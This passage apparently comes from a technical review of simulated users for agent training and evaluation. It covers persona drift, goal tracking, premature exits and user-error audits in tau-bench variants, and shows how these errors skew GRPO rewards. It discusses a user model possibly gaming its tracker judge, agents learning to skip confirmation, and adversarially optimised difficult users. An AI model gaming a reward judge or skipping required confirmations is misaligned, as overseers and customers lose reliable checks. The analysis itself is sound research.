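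Another simple remedy is to relabel the conversation history given to the model. The Salesforce software labels the customer's own earlier messages "assistant" and presumably labels the hotel's "user". *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), a system for generating conversations between a client and an adviser, stores each message under its speaker's name. Before either model replies, the system labels that model's own messages "self" and the other's "partner". Luo and Laban compared this with a standard labelled transcript, using 50 personas with three conversations each and up to 20 messages per conversation. Human annotators found no echoing with the new labels. However, the clients in that test were asking for advice, and the other speaker wasn't trying to sell them anything.

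### Why a closed deal hides the fault

The Salesforce researchers measured echoing only in the 93.2% of runs that ended in a completed transaction, to separate role-keeping from task performance. So every echo in their figures occurred in a conversation that an ordinary completion check would have counted as a success. Including the other 6.8% of runs could change the average by only a few points.

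They trained no agents, but the group-relative advantage shows when such an echo would affect training. If the hotel is the agent in training and earns 1 for any booking, four attempts that all end in a booking have equal rewards, so the echoes have no effect. The reward could instead be the hotel's own score from its brief, which includes 0.1 points per dollar of profit and one point per extra amenity. Suppose the customer declines the late checkout in two attempts, and in the other two it echoes and the hotel books the upgrade. If late checkout costs the hotel nothing, the echoed attempts earn three points more. The advantages are then −1, −1, +1 and +1, and the algorithm reinforces whatever the hotel wrote before the customer's echo.

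It is less clear whether echoing usually harms the customer. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that deal values varied substantially within a single set-up, but that doesn't show that the echoed deals were worse, and the car buyer did rather well.

The rates also depend on the judge. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that AI researchers reviewed 150 conversations and that GPT-4o agreed with them in 91.1% of cases. (The percentages published for each domain are consistent with 30 conversations per domain, or 90 in all, but not with 50 per domain.) On a further sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0% of conversations, Claude Haiku in 40.9% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that their published rates may be too low. But GPT-4o had already flagged slightly more conversations than the human reviewers did, so the other judges were probably producing false positives. The ranking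 of models is more reliable than any single percentage.

A more serious limit for this subject is that these customers were negotiating agents, with tools, a score to maximize and an opponent. A simulated user in training usually has none of these and mainly supplies information. The perspective lock of Luo and colleagues bans requests, which would make bargaining impossible. Echoing may well be rarer in such users. Shekkizhar and colleagues mention CRMArena-Pro, a test of business agents whose developers found that their simulated user departed from its persona in one of 20 sampled conversations (5%). The Salesforce rates therefore show what can happen when a simulated customer has to hold out against a seller, but they are not an estimate for simulated users in general.

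### Does a longer conversation cause drift?

The first echo came at turn 7.6 on average, and conversations with an echo lasted slightly longer than those without (9.6 turns against 8.7). GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 seldom echoed, but when they did, it was earlier, around turns 3 and 4. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the model attends less to its brief as the conversation grows.

The stage of the deal could also explain these figures. A conversation of about nine turns reaches its closing around turn eight, when someone has to summarize the offer and confirm the booking. The seller normally does this, and in the printed hotel transcripts the customer slips into the seller's role while doing it.

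Jeong and colleagues observed user-role activation weaken as conversations went on, which points more directly to length. They replayed the agent's side of 100 real conversations of 20 to 40 messages and had Qwen 3.5 9B write the user's side. Activation declined whether the prompt contained only the goal or also the user's demographics, writing style or full profile. Demographic details raised average activation but made the decline steeper. However, activation is only a rough guide to behaviour. Its correlation with how closely a simulated user resembles the real one is 0.43, or 0.31 after accounting for the length of the replies.

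By contrast, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found no steady growth in drift among simulated users in τ-bench. At each turn they compared the probabilities that a test model (q) and GPT-4.1 (p) assigned to the user's next words:

D_t = KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two models make identical predictions. For two small open models and one with 70 billion parameters, it stayed within a fairly narrow band from early to late turns. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium, in which some force pulls a drifting model back. To test for such a force, they fitted the change from one turn to the next to the current level:

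D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t

A negative b means that high values tend to fall. Without reminders, they found b = −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. However, b would also be near −1 if the divergence fluctuated randomly around a fixed average, since a lower reading would be likely to follow an unusually high one. So the result doesn't require a restoring force or any drift. The measure also misses any lapse that GPT-4.1 would make too.

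The findings may conflict because they come from different kinds of conversation. In τ-bench, the clerk keeps asking about the order, which repeatedly brings the customer back to its goal. In an open conversation, many turns may pass without anything reminding the customer of its brief.

### Reminding the model who it is

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried to refresh the customer's identity every few turns by attaching a reminder to one of its own earlier messages, but the model treated the reminder as part of its normal writing and began to reproduce it in messages to the seller. In one case, the customer told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed and then added, under a heading, that it was a customer agent.

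Dongre and colleagues had more success with reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7. Divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by 6% to 12%, and a judge's scores for how well the user kept to its profile and goal rose by 16% to 27%. The smallest Llama's score, for example, rose from 2.84 to 3.30 out of 5.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026) tested the timing and content of reminders. Four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated those turns on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

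Some students received the full persona again and others a two-sentence reminder to follow it. These came either three times per conversation, on a fixed schedule, or whenever the score had moved far enough from its first value. In a fifth condition, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with how it behaved at the start and wrote a specific instruction, such as to show more restlessness. The student saw each reminder for only one reply, and the friend never saw it, which avoids the problem in the Salesforce experiment.

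| Reminder | First score | Last score | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Leins and colleagues found no evidence that waiting for drift before sending a reminder works better than sending reminders on a fixed schedule. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but the effect wore off quickly. With the full persona repeated on a fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between two ratings when there was a reminder in between, and fell by an average of 5.2 points when there wasn't.

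The 87% figure for specific instructions covers only the period after the second rating, by which time the scores had already dropped steeply. Over the whole conversation, the average fell by 7.7 points with these instructions and by 19.9 without reminders, so the drop was about 61% smaller. The model that wrote the instructions was also given the same 18 items that the judges used, so the instructions may partly have steered the simulated student toward satisfying the questionnaire. The study also has no human baseline, and the number of symptoms a real student with ADHD shows might also vary over a long chat.

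For a simulated customer, repeating the whole brief on a fixed schedule is the easiest of these methods to adopt, since it needs no monitoring. However, a model that has just reread its private facts may be quicker to reveal them, a risk these experiments did not measure. Specific instructions are meant to keep the model consistent with its own early behaviour, so if the model playing Mei Davis, the terse shop customer, starts out chatty, they would help to keep her chatty.

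## Users who lose track of their goal or end the conversation wrongly

A simulated user can stay in character yet forget one of its requests or say goodbye while the agent is still working. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, read about 50 conversations (52 according to the text, 50 according to the table) to find out what goes wrong. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, played the users. Their briefs came from τ-bench's shop and airline tasks and from MultiWOZ, an older collection of booking tasks set in Cambridge.

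| Failure | Share of failures | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 33% | Asks to return two items when the brief says to return one and exchange the other |
| Contradiction | 23% | Makes up credit card details that, according to the brief, it doesn't have |
| Wrongful termination | 21% | Leaves before the agent has replied, or carries on until the conversation reaches its maximum length |
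| Poor length management | 12% | Runs out of turns with some flights still to book |
| Misprioritization | 11% | Keeps pressing for something impossible, or leaves after finishing one part of its goal |

The percentages add up to 100 because they are shares of the failures found, so the 21% doesn't mean that one conversation in five ended wrongly. Mehri and colleagues don't give the number of failures. The categories also overlap. A user who leaves after the first of two tasks has ended the conversation too early, but the table counts this as misprioritization. Problems with the ending could account for as much as 44% of failures if all such cases and the users who ran out of turns are included.

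The published prompt already forbids the early exit. The user may send its stop signal only in a separate final message, never with a question or request. The user must also reveal information gradually and finish within 20 messages, half of them the agent's. Small models may have had trouble doing both.

### What a wrong ending does to the reward

An agent gets no reward if the user leaves before it has acted, and its own behaviour affects when the user leaves. The shop's policy tells the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it changes an order. If the user says yes and adds the stop signal in the same message, the conversation ends before the agent can make the change. If the agent asks for confirmation in two of four attempts and issues the return without asking in the other two, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training would therefore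 teach the agent to change orders without asking.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) amends the user instructions for τ²-bench so that a task is complete only when the agent has reported the outcome, not when the user gives consent. The user must also never put a stop signal in a message that authorizes an action or asks a question. These changes were meant to reduce the variation in success rates caused by premature exits.

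If the user keeps talking after the agent has finished the task, the reward depends on how the software handles the turn limit. The agent still gets 1 if the software scores the database when the turns run out, but 0 if the software treats reaching the limit as a failure. If the user fills the extra turns with requests that aren't in its brief, training would favour agents that resist a customer's further requests, including sensible ones.

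### A record of the goal, updated every turn

The remedy that Mehri and colleagues propose, User Goal State Tracking, is a running record of what the user has done and what remains. GPT-4o first splits the brief into parts and sorts them into five types:

- task objectives, such as booking a flight
- requirements attached to an objective, such as one checked bag
- preferences, such as the cheapest fare
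- the user's profile, which covers personal facts and mood
- the user's policy, meaning rules of conduct such as revealing little about oneself

After every turn (one user message and the agent's reply), a language model reads the conversation and updates the status of each part separately. Objectives and requirements start as incomplete and can become attempted or complete. "Attempted" means the user did enough, but something outside its control, such as the agent or the shop's system, prevented success. Preferences start as misaligned and become aligned once the user has expressed them. Profile and policy start as aligned, and a single lapse makes them misaligned for the rest of the conversation.

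In an invented example, a customer in a hurry wants to cancel an order for headphones, get the refund on a gift card, and have a second order sent to his office. He gives his email address only if asked. In the first turn he asks for the cancellation and the gift card refund, and the agent asks for his email. In the second he gives it, and the agent asks him to confirm. In the third he says yes, and the agent cancels the order and reports the refund.

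| Part of the brief | Type | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in a hurry | Profile | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Gives email only if asked | Policy | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Cancel the headphones | Objective | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Complete |
| Refund to gift card | Preference | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
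| Change the other delivery | Objective | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| Send it to the office | Requirement | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete | Incomplete |

If the customer now sends the stop signal, the agent scores 0, because the correct database contains an address change that the customer never requested. The user still scores 70%, which is the average of the success rates for the five types, (100 + 100 + 50 + 0 + 100) / 5. If the model playing the customer had seen the table before writing its fourth message, the table would have reminded it that a request was still open. If it had asked for the change and the shop had refused, the status would be "attempted", which counts as a success for the user.

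A record of the user's progress has to include whether each attempt succeeded. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) tested simulated users who have a ranked list of acceptable choices, such as five taxi models, and should stop once one booking succeeds. One version of its tracker stored only which options the user had tried and which were left. In 252 of 500 runs, the user booked a taxi and then kept asking for the remaining models. This version had a goal success rate of 35.0%, compared with 72.6% for a user with no tracker. The full method, which also has the user reason about its progress, reached 93.2%.

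### Showing the record and training on it

Mehri and colleagues used the record in three ways. The simplest was to show the user model the current state before each message. Next, they had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, play users with the record in view and write out its reasoning about the remaining goals. They fine-tuned the two small models on 1,000 of these conversations so that the models would keep track of their goals by themselves. Lastly, they trained the fine-tuned models further using GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, with a reward derived from the tracker.

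The table gives the average success rates. MultiWOZ Challenge is a harder set of 150 briefs that the researchers wrote because Llama 3.1 8B already scored over 95% on the original ones.

| Simulated user and briefs | Prompt only | State shown | Fine-tuned | With GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, airline | 82.7 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 91.5 |
| Qwen 7B, shop | 82.0 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MultiWOZ Challenge | 61.3 | 63.7 | 72.3 | 75.4 |
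| Llama 8B, airline | 81.8 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| Llama 8B, shop | 82.8 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 85.7 |
| Llama 8B, MultiWOZ Challenge | 72.9 | 71.6 | 73.7 | 80.0 |

The study reports gains over the prompt-only user of up to 5.4 points from showing the state, 11.0 from fine-tuning and 14.1 from reinforcement learning. Typical gains were smaller, and some simulated users got worse. Gemma 3 27B, one of three larger models tested without training, fell from an average of 83.0% to 73.9% on MultiWOZ Challenge when it was shown the state. The best sign that training generalizes is that both small models gained about nine points on the airline tasks, although the training data contained no airline briefs.

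It is also doubtful that the tracking itself explains the gain from showing the state. The researchers compared this method with repeating only the brief before each message, with no record of progress. Averaged over 15 comparisons (five models on three sets of briefs), the two methods were practically equal. The researchers conclude that the full state generally works better, and it did in 10 of the comparisons, but in the other five the brief alone was sometimes far ahead.

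On MultiWOZ Challenge, training raised Llama's success on task objectives from 86.1% to 99.7%, but its fidelity to the profile fell from 73.6% to 59.0%, a shift that the averages hide. A developer who needs simulated customers to complete their tasks would accept this trade-off, but one testing how an agent handles different personalities might not.

### The tracker as reward and yardstick

In the last stage of training, the user model earns half a point after each message for each of five conditions it meets, one for each type of goal part. The final evaluation measures success with the same tracker. Qwen 2.5 72B is the judge in the evaluation and apparently also in training. The model may learn to follow its brief, or it may learn to write messages that this judge scores as following it, for instance by stating its mood so plainly that the judge is sure to detect it.

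Mehri and colleagues compared the judge with people. Ten graduate-level annotators tracked the goals in 30 random conversations, and 85.7% of their statuses matched the model's. Agreement was lowest, at 72.7%, on the user's policy, which is also where the simulated users scored worst. GPT-4o also divided the briefs into parts accurately, with 98% precision and 96% recall. These checks support the tracker, but the researchers don't report a comparable test in which people scored both trained and untrained users. A judge that agrees with people about ordinary conversations can still overrate a model trained to score well with it.

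The other measures don't resolve this doubt. The similarity in meaning between the user's messages and its brief rose slightly for Llama and stayed the same for Qwen. Naturalness, which Qwen 2.5 72B also rated, fell a little for both (from 4.05 to 3.85 out of 5 for Llama). The doubt is smaller for fine-tuning, which imitates conversations and doesn't directly maximize the judge's score. In the best case, Qwen on MultiWOZ Challenge, fine-tuning alone accounted for 11.0 of the 14.1 points. For Llama on the same briefs, however, reinforcement learning accounted for 6.3 of the 7.1 points.

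The record also has no entry for how the conversation ends, which is a more important gap for wrongful endings. A user who completes everything and then keeps talking until the turn limit still gets a perfect score. A user who asks for a return and leaves before the agent issues it should count as incomplete, but a lenient judge might call that an attempt. Mehri and colleagues also don't repeat their count of the five failures for the trained models, so it is unclear how many wrongful endings the training removed.

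*TRACER* (2026), another method for training simulated users, lowers the reward when a simulated session differs in length from a reference session. That may make the simulated user more realistic, but the right length also depends on the agent, since a user needs to stay longer with a slow one.

Having people evaluate the finished conversations would avoid the problem of the shared measure. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on programming tasks that they must discuss with a simulated user, had human annotators assess conversations with and without a revision step in its simulated user. The revision step raised the share of conversations with no fault on three criteria, including pursuit of the stated goal, from 82.5% to 97.5%.

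### A ledger and a test of validity

*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) adapts the goal record for users who are meant to be difficult. Its ledger marks each part of the goal as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or a user error. The last status is new and lets the system separate the user's mistakes from the agent's. A planner uses the ledger and the conversation to decide what the user does next and whether to stop. A separate model call then writes the message from this plan alone. Because that call doesn't include the brief, the message can't reveal anything the planner left out. The software adds the stop signal, so the message can't end the conversation by accident.

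The researchers then searched for planner instructions that make the agent fail. The easiest way to do that would be a user who leaves early or never says what it wants, so they score each conversation as

R = −(share of sub-tasks completed) − β · (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0)

with β = 5. The share is never more than 1, so an invalid conversation always scores worse than a valid one. A conversation is valid if the user has conveyed all the information that the task requires and has been natural, consistent, willing to make progress, not too repetitive, and really interested in its goal. Language models judge all of this.

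With users optimized in this way, the chance that an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash would solve a shop task in all four attempts fell from 32.0% to 10.0%. The researchers discarded invalid conversations and tried again, up to 15 times per task, so these figures include only valid ones. In the shop, 90% to 100% of the optimized users' conversations were valid on the first attempt, compared with 46% to 96% for the hand-written difficult users of Shim and colleagues.

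Validity is hard to judge, though. Two people assessed 100 of the conversations, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated judge's agreement with the two people on overall validity was 0.68 and 0.84. On whether the user had conveyed all the necessary information, it was only 0.34 and 0.74, and the two people agreed with each other moderately (0.53). The judge usually erred by rejecting conversations that people would accept. Sharma and colleagues consider this the safer error, since it keeps bad conversations out of the results.

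Rerunning conversations until the user has stated its whole goal can favor those with goal leakage. Shim and colleagues, who also use this method, looked into why some conversations fail their check. In 10 of 37 simulations, the user had left out something that would have been unnatural to mention, such as what to do if a ticket is unavailable when the agent has already booked it. Requiring every item to come up will therefore keep more conversations in which the user volunteers its fallback.

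A transcript that Sharma and colleagues present as an agent's failure shows how hard it can be to assign blame. The customer is Mei Davis again, with a different brief. She asks to exchange a broken office chair for the same item and gives the item number. The agent tells her that the replacement must be a different version and lists eleven. In a message that begins "Okay--chef's knife ready", she picks a black leather chair with adjustable armrests, and she later confirms the choice. The agent reports that it has exchanged the chair for the black one, but its tool call requested the original item again. The agent did fail, because it misinformed her. But the user had also dropped its request from a few messages earlier, and the tool call correctly followed that earlier request.

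### Leaving only with evidence

*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents for financial work, requires the simulated user to justify ending the conversation. The user has a trading strategy in mind and reveals its details only when asked. The agent has at most six turns to find market data on the web, test the strategy on past prices and deliver a report.

At every turn, the simulated user (Claude Opus 4.8) fills in a structured decision before its message goes out. It chooses one of five actions: answer a question, push for unfinished work, point out an inconsistency, close the session satisfied, or leave dissatisfied. It also marks each of its goals as met, missing, uncertain or not applicable, and cites the messages or files that support this. A program then rejects the decision if the user

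- marks a goal as met without citing anything from the agent
- closes while a core goal is unmet
- leaves dissatisfied without evidence
- asks for more work in its closing message

The user gets up to six further tries, with the reasons for the rejection, and if all fail the run doesn't count.

Two financial experts examined 60 of the 150 sessions. In three (5%), they found a user error that could have made a correct agent fail, most often because the user left while the agent was still working. The user left 41 of the 60 sessions, so at most 3 of the 41 exits were premature. A stronger model probably explains part of this low rate. Cao and colleagues did not run the same user without the evidence rule, so the rule's own effect is unknown.

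The rule did less to stop the user from ending sessions too easily. The user declared itself satisfied in 35 of the 150 sessions, and all 35 failed at least one of the evaluation's program checks. In 29 of them, the agent had not delivered the trade log or the prices, although the user is supposed to close only when the reported returns can be traced to trade dates and prices. The program checks that the user cites something, but not that the cited file proves the claim. The user also reads only 12,000 characters of the delivered files per turn, so it may not see what is missing.

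These premature approvals cannot make the agent pass when it shouldn't, because a session passes only if the user is satisfied and none of 15 separate checks fails. They can still make it fail a session it should have passed, since a stricter customer might have asked for the trade log and got it. The agent also scores 0 if the user walks out or the session reaches the turn limit, whoever is at fault. However, an agent in training would have learned nothing from these particular errors, because no session passed and every group of attempts would have had equal rewards.

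## Counting user errors in τ²-bench and what they do to the reward

The experts who reviewed FINCosmos looked for user errors that could have made a correct agent fail. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025) had already distinguished such errors from less serious ones. It calls a user error **critical** if it prevents the agent from completing the task, for example because the user asks for something that contradicts its own goal, and **benign** if the agent can still complete the task. The benchmark keeps the shop and the airline from τ-bench and adds a telecom company whose customers need help with their phones.

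GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. Two annotators read each conversation alongside the user's general guidelines, its brief and the record of all tool calls. They checked whether each user message followed the guidelines and the brief, used any tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally and consistently.

| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | Total |
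|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Shop | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

The published table lists three critical errors in telecom, and the text twice gives the rate as 6%, so the table's caption, which says there were none, is almost certainly wrong. With only 50 conversations in each sample, the difference between three critical errors and six could easily be chance, but the fall in total errors from 20 to 8 probably isn't.

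These definitions matter for training because they count an error that makes the task too easy as benign, since it doesn't prevent the agent from completing the task. The critical error rates therefore cover only attempts that may have failed because of a user error. Any errors that wrongly helped the agent pass are mixed in with the other benign errors.

### A phone the user can check

In the shop tasks, the simulated customer has only the information in its brief and the agent's messages. In the telecom tasks, it also has a simulated phone with 30 functions, 15 that read the phone's state and 15 that change it.

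In one task, John Smith's phone shows no service because the software has switched on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card. The agent asks whether airplane mode is on. The model playing John calls a function that reads the phone's status, then reports that it is. He switches it off at the agent's request, but there is still no signal. The agent then has him check the SIM card. The phone doesn't recognize it, so the agent has him put it back in. The status bar now shows full signal, so John says thank you and ends the conversation.

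The phone supplies facts that the user might otherwise make up. The prompt tells John to use a function only when the agent has asked for that action, and to refuse if the agent asks for several actions at once. He also has a clear condition for leaving, because his brief says to consider the problem solved once the status bar shows a signal.

An early goodbye also does less harm in this task than in the shop, where the agent usually takes the last step. Here John takes the last step of the repair himself, and the reward depends only on whether the phone has service at the end.

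Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate to this design, but the telecom briefs are also simpler. John's contains a complaint, his name and number, a mild show of frustration and the condition for success. Ivan Hernandez, a shop customer, has to ask about a delivery and then try to cancel an air purifier. If that isn't possible, he has to try to cancel the whole order, but he must cancel nothing if the refund can't go to a gift card. The researchers didn't test the telecom briefs without the phone, and they had not yet tried user tools in the shop or the airline, so the audit can't separate the two explanations.

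Later evidence about telecom is mixed. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako et al., 2026) translated the three domains into Japanese and adapted names, addresses and prices. GPT-5.6 Sol then read each failed attempt and attributed the failure to the agent, the user or the evaluation itself. With two strong agents and GLM-5.2 as the user, it attributed the failure to the user in only 2 of 684 telecom attempts, compared with 52 of 684 in retail and 8 of 300 in airline. But in the English baseline of another adaptation, critical user errors were about as common in telecom as in the other domains.

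### Errors that help and errors that hinder

That adaptation is the work of Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, who tested agents in five languages used in Southeast Asia. They used a review prompt from *τ-Knowledge*, another 2026 extension of τ-bench, which divides critical user errors into two kinds:

- An error is **critical and helped** if it lets the agent succeed inappropriately, for example because the user supplies information that it should have kept back.
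- An error is **critical and hindered** if it makes the task harder or impossible, for example because the user gives wrong information or contradicts its brief.

The judge was a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-5-mini played the agent, and Qwen3-235B played the user. The table shows the English baseline, with each conversation counted once, under its most serious user error.

| Domain | Conversations | Critical | Minor | No error |
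|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 150 | 38 (25%) | 48 (32%) | 64 (43%) |
| Shop | 342 | 68 (20%) | 136 (40%) | 138 (40%) |
| Telecom | 342 | 78 (23%) | 116 (34%) | 148 (43%) |

These critical rates are much higher than in the τ²-bench audit, partly because they include errors that helped. The user model also differs, and the judge had strict instructions to count as invented any factual detail that doesn't follow from the user's brief. A judge that applied this literally might flag details the user had correctly read off the phone, which would explain why telecom lost its advantage.

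The published counts combine errors that help the agent with errors that hinder it, but the types of error give some indication of the balance. In the English airline conversations, the judge recorded 26 critical cases of invention, 15 of inconsistent behaviour, 13 of breaking the guidelines and 9 of ending too early (one error can belong to several types). It recorded no critical cases of revealing information early in these conversations, and only two in the 3,000 airline conversations across all language settings. Most of these critical errors probably hindered the agent, because invented facts and early exits are more likely to obstruct it than to help it.

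The J-tau figures suggest the opposite. Yano and colleagues report critical errors, defined as errors that affect the evaluation result, in 23.9% of conversations with GLM-5.2 as both agent and user. But in their main results that agent failed at most 18.4% of its attempts in any domain. If the two sets of conversations are comparable, some of the critical errors must have occurred in attempts that passed. Either those errors helped the agent, or the judge called errors critical when they made no difference. J-tau's attribution of failures doesn't show which, because the judge read only attempts that had scored 0 for that analysis.

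### Errors per reply and per conversation

A developer can also reduce both kinds of error by giving the user less freedom. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has 516 tasks in which an agent uses everyday apps and sometimes has to consult the user. For example, the agent might have to return a shirt and discover that the user recently bought several. The user's private knowledge is a fixed list of questions and answers, and in this example the list would say which shirt the user meant.

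When the agent asks something, the model playing the user decides whether the question matches one on the list. If it does, the user gives the listed answer in its own words; otherwise it deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". A program can then check from the matched questions whether the agent asked for everything it needed. The user has no long brief to lose track of, but it can still match a question to the wrong entry, and so give a wrong answer or reveal something the agent didn't ask about.

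For a user like this, it is natural to measure the share of wrong replies, whereas the τ²-bench audit gives errors relative to the number of conversations. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a longer conversation has more opportunities for error. If each reply is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong reply in a conversation with n replies is

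1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per reply, a conversation with ten replies has a 9.6% chance of containing an error, and one with two replies has about a 2% chance. If users wrote ten messages per conversation, the 40% rate for shop customers in the τ²-bench audit would correspond to about 5% per message, and the 16% rate for telecom to less than 2%. A user who answers one or two narrow questions can therefore seem far more reliable than a shop customer, even if both make mistakes equally often per message.

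For training, the rate of user errors per conversation is more useful because the agent receives one reward for the whole attempt, though only errors that change that reward matter.

### One spoiled attempt in eight

Suppose the agent attempts a shop task eight times and deserves to succeed every time. Without user errors, all eight rewards are 1 and every group-relative advantage is zero. Now suppose the user leaves one of the conversations before the agent can process the return. The rewards are seven 1s and a 0, with a mean of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.331. The spoiled attempt gets an advantage of

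(0 − 0.875) / 0.331 = −2.65

and the other seven get +0.38 each. In general, if a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). An unusual result in a group therefore gets a large advantage, whether or not the agent was responsible for it.

The eight advantages add up to zero, so the positive and negative pushes roughly cancel for anything that all eight attempts have in common, such as looking up the customer's account. The remaining push is away from whatever the agent did differently in the spoiled attempt, such as an extra question or an unusual turn of phrase.

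The opposite case can occur with Ivan Hernandez. Suppose he paid by credit card. The shop refunds the original payment method, so the correct outcome is to cancel nothing. In seven attempts, the agent cancels the order without telling him where the money will go, and fails. In the eighth, the user says at the start that he doesn't want to cancel unless the refund can go to a gift card. The agent is no more careful than before, but because the user has stated the condition, it leaves the order alone. That attempt gets +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38. Leakage often doesn't change the reward, but here it does, and the algorithm strongly reinforces an attempt in which the agent still failed to explain the refund unprompted.

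Spoiled groups can be common even when spoiled conversations are fairly rare. If each attempt has a 12% chance of a critical error, independent of the other attempts, and every such error fails the attempt, the share of groups of eight with at least one is

1 − 0.88⁸ = 64%

At telecom's 6% critical error rate, 39% of groups contain at least one such error. Both figures are upper estimates of the harm, because a critical error changes nothing if the agent was going to fail anyway. For an agent that would succeed half the time without user errors, a 12% error rate changes a reward in only 39% of groups. Errors may also cluster in certain tasks, since a brief that causes one error may well cause another, and the same number of errors would then affect fewer groups.

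User errors account for a larger share of failures as the agent improves, because the agent makes fewer mistakes while the user keeps making the same number. The table shows what that share would be if user errors were independent of what the agent does.

| Attempts that deserve to succeed | User's share of failures at 6% critical errors | User's share of failures at 12% critical errors |
|---|---|---|
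| 50% | 6% | 11% |
| 80% | 19% | 32% |
| 95% | 53% | 70% |
| 99% | 86% | 92% |

Late in training, then, many groups with unequal rewards may be unequal only because of user errors. Errors that help the agent have the greatest effect when it rarely succeeds on its own. If the agent solves a task in only 1% of attempts, but user errors make it succeed in 5% of the rest, about five out of six successes are undeserved.

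GLM-5.2, a strong agent in J-tau, passed 279 of 342 shop attempts, and the judge attributed 36 of its 63 failures to the user. An agent trained on those rewards would have received more than half of its zeros because of user errors.

### Which errors average out

A single spoiled attempt can push the agent in a wrong direction, but training uses many groups. If user errors are unrelated to what the agent does, the directions vary from group to group and largely cancel. Let a be the share of attempts in which some way of handling a task deserves to succeed. Let h be the chance that the user spoils a deserved success, and g the chance that it hands over an undeserved one. The average reward is then

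g + (1 − h − g) · a

Suppose that without user errors, one approach would succeed 80% of the time and another 60%. With h = 12% and g = 5%, the observed success rates are about 71% and 55%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to just under 17, but the better approach still scores higher. The agent learns more slowly, and the developer needs more attempts to tell a real improvement from noise, but random user errors don't teach the agent to prefer the worse approach.

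This no longer holds if the agent's behaviour affects how often the user makes a mistake, as when a customer confirms a change and leaves before the agent can make it. Suppose that, without user errors, an agent that asks for confirmation would succeed 90% of the time and one that doesn't ask would succeed 80% of the time. If the user leaves too soon in 20% of the first agent's attempts, its success rate falls to 72%, below the second agent's 80%. More training doesn't correct this, because each additional group still favours not asking, on average.

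The counts below can help show whether agents differ in this way. They cover 342 attempts per agent in J-tau's shop, always with GLM-5.2 as the user. In the last column, the user's general guidelines were in English instead of Japanese.

| Agent | Passed | Agent's fault | User's fault | Evaluation's fault | User's fault, English guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 | 12 |
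| Qwen3.5 397B | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 259 | 61 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 249 | 49 | 37 | 7 | 19 |
| llm-jp 4.1 33B | 234 | 79 | 21 | 8 | 10 |

The user model and the tasks are the same in every row, yet the number of failures caused by the user ranges from 15 to 37. Some of the variation is surely chance, and the judge had to name a single main cause even when both sides had made mistakes. But a range this wide suggests that some agents provoke more user errors than others. So it looks unsafe to assume, as Lu and colleagues did, that user errors don't affect comparisons between agents.

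The counts don't show what the agents did to provoke the errors. Yano and colleagues report that most of the user-caused failures came from the user ending the conversation before the task was complete. One agent may prompt this more than another by asking for confirmation more often, or by wording a progress report so that it sounds final. If the agent in training varies in these ways from one attempt to the next, it will learn to avoid whatever makes this particular simulated user leave.

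Faults in the task itself, such as a brief that doesn't specify the payment method, also add noise, and an audit can mistake them for user errors. J-tau found that about 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were still invalid, which a better user model can't fix.

### Discarding spoiled attempts

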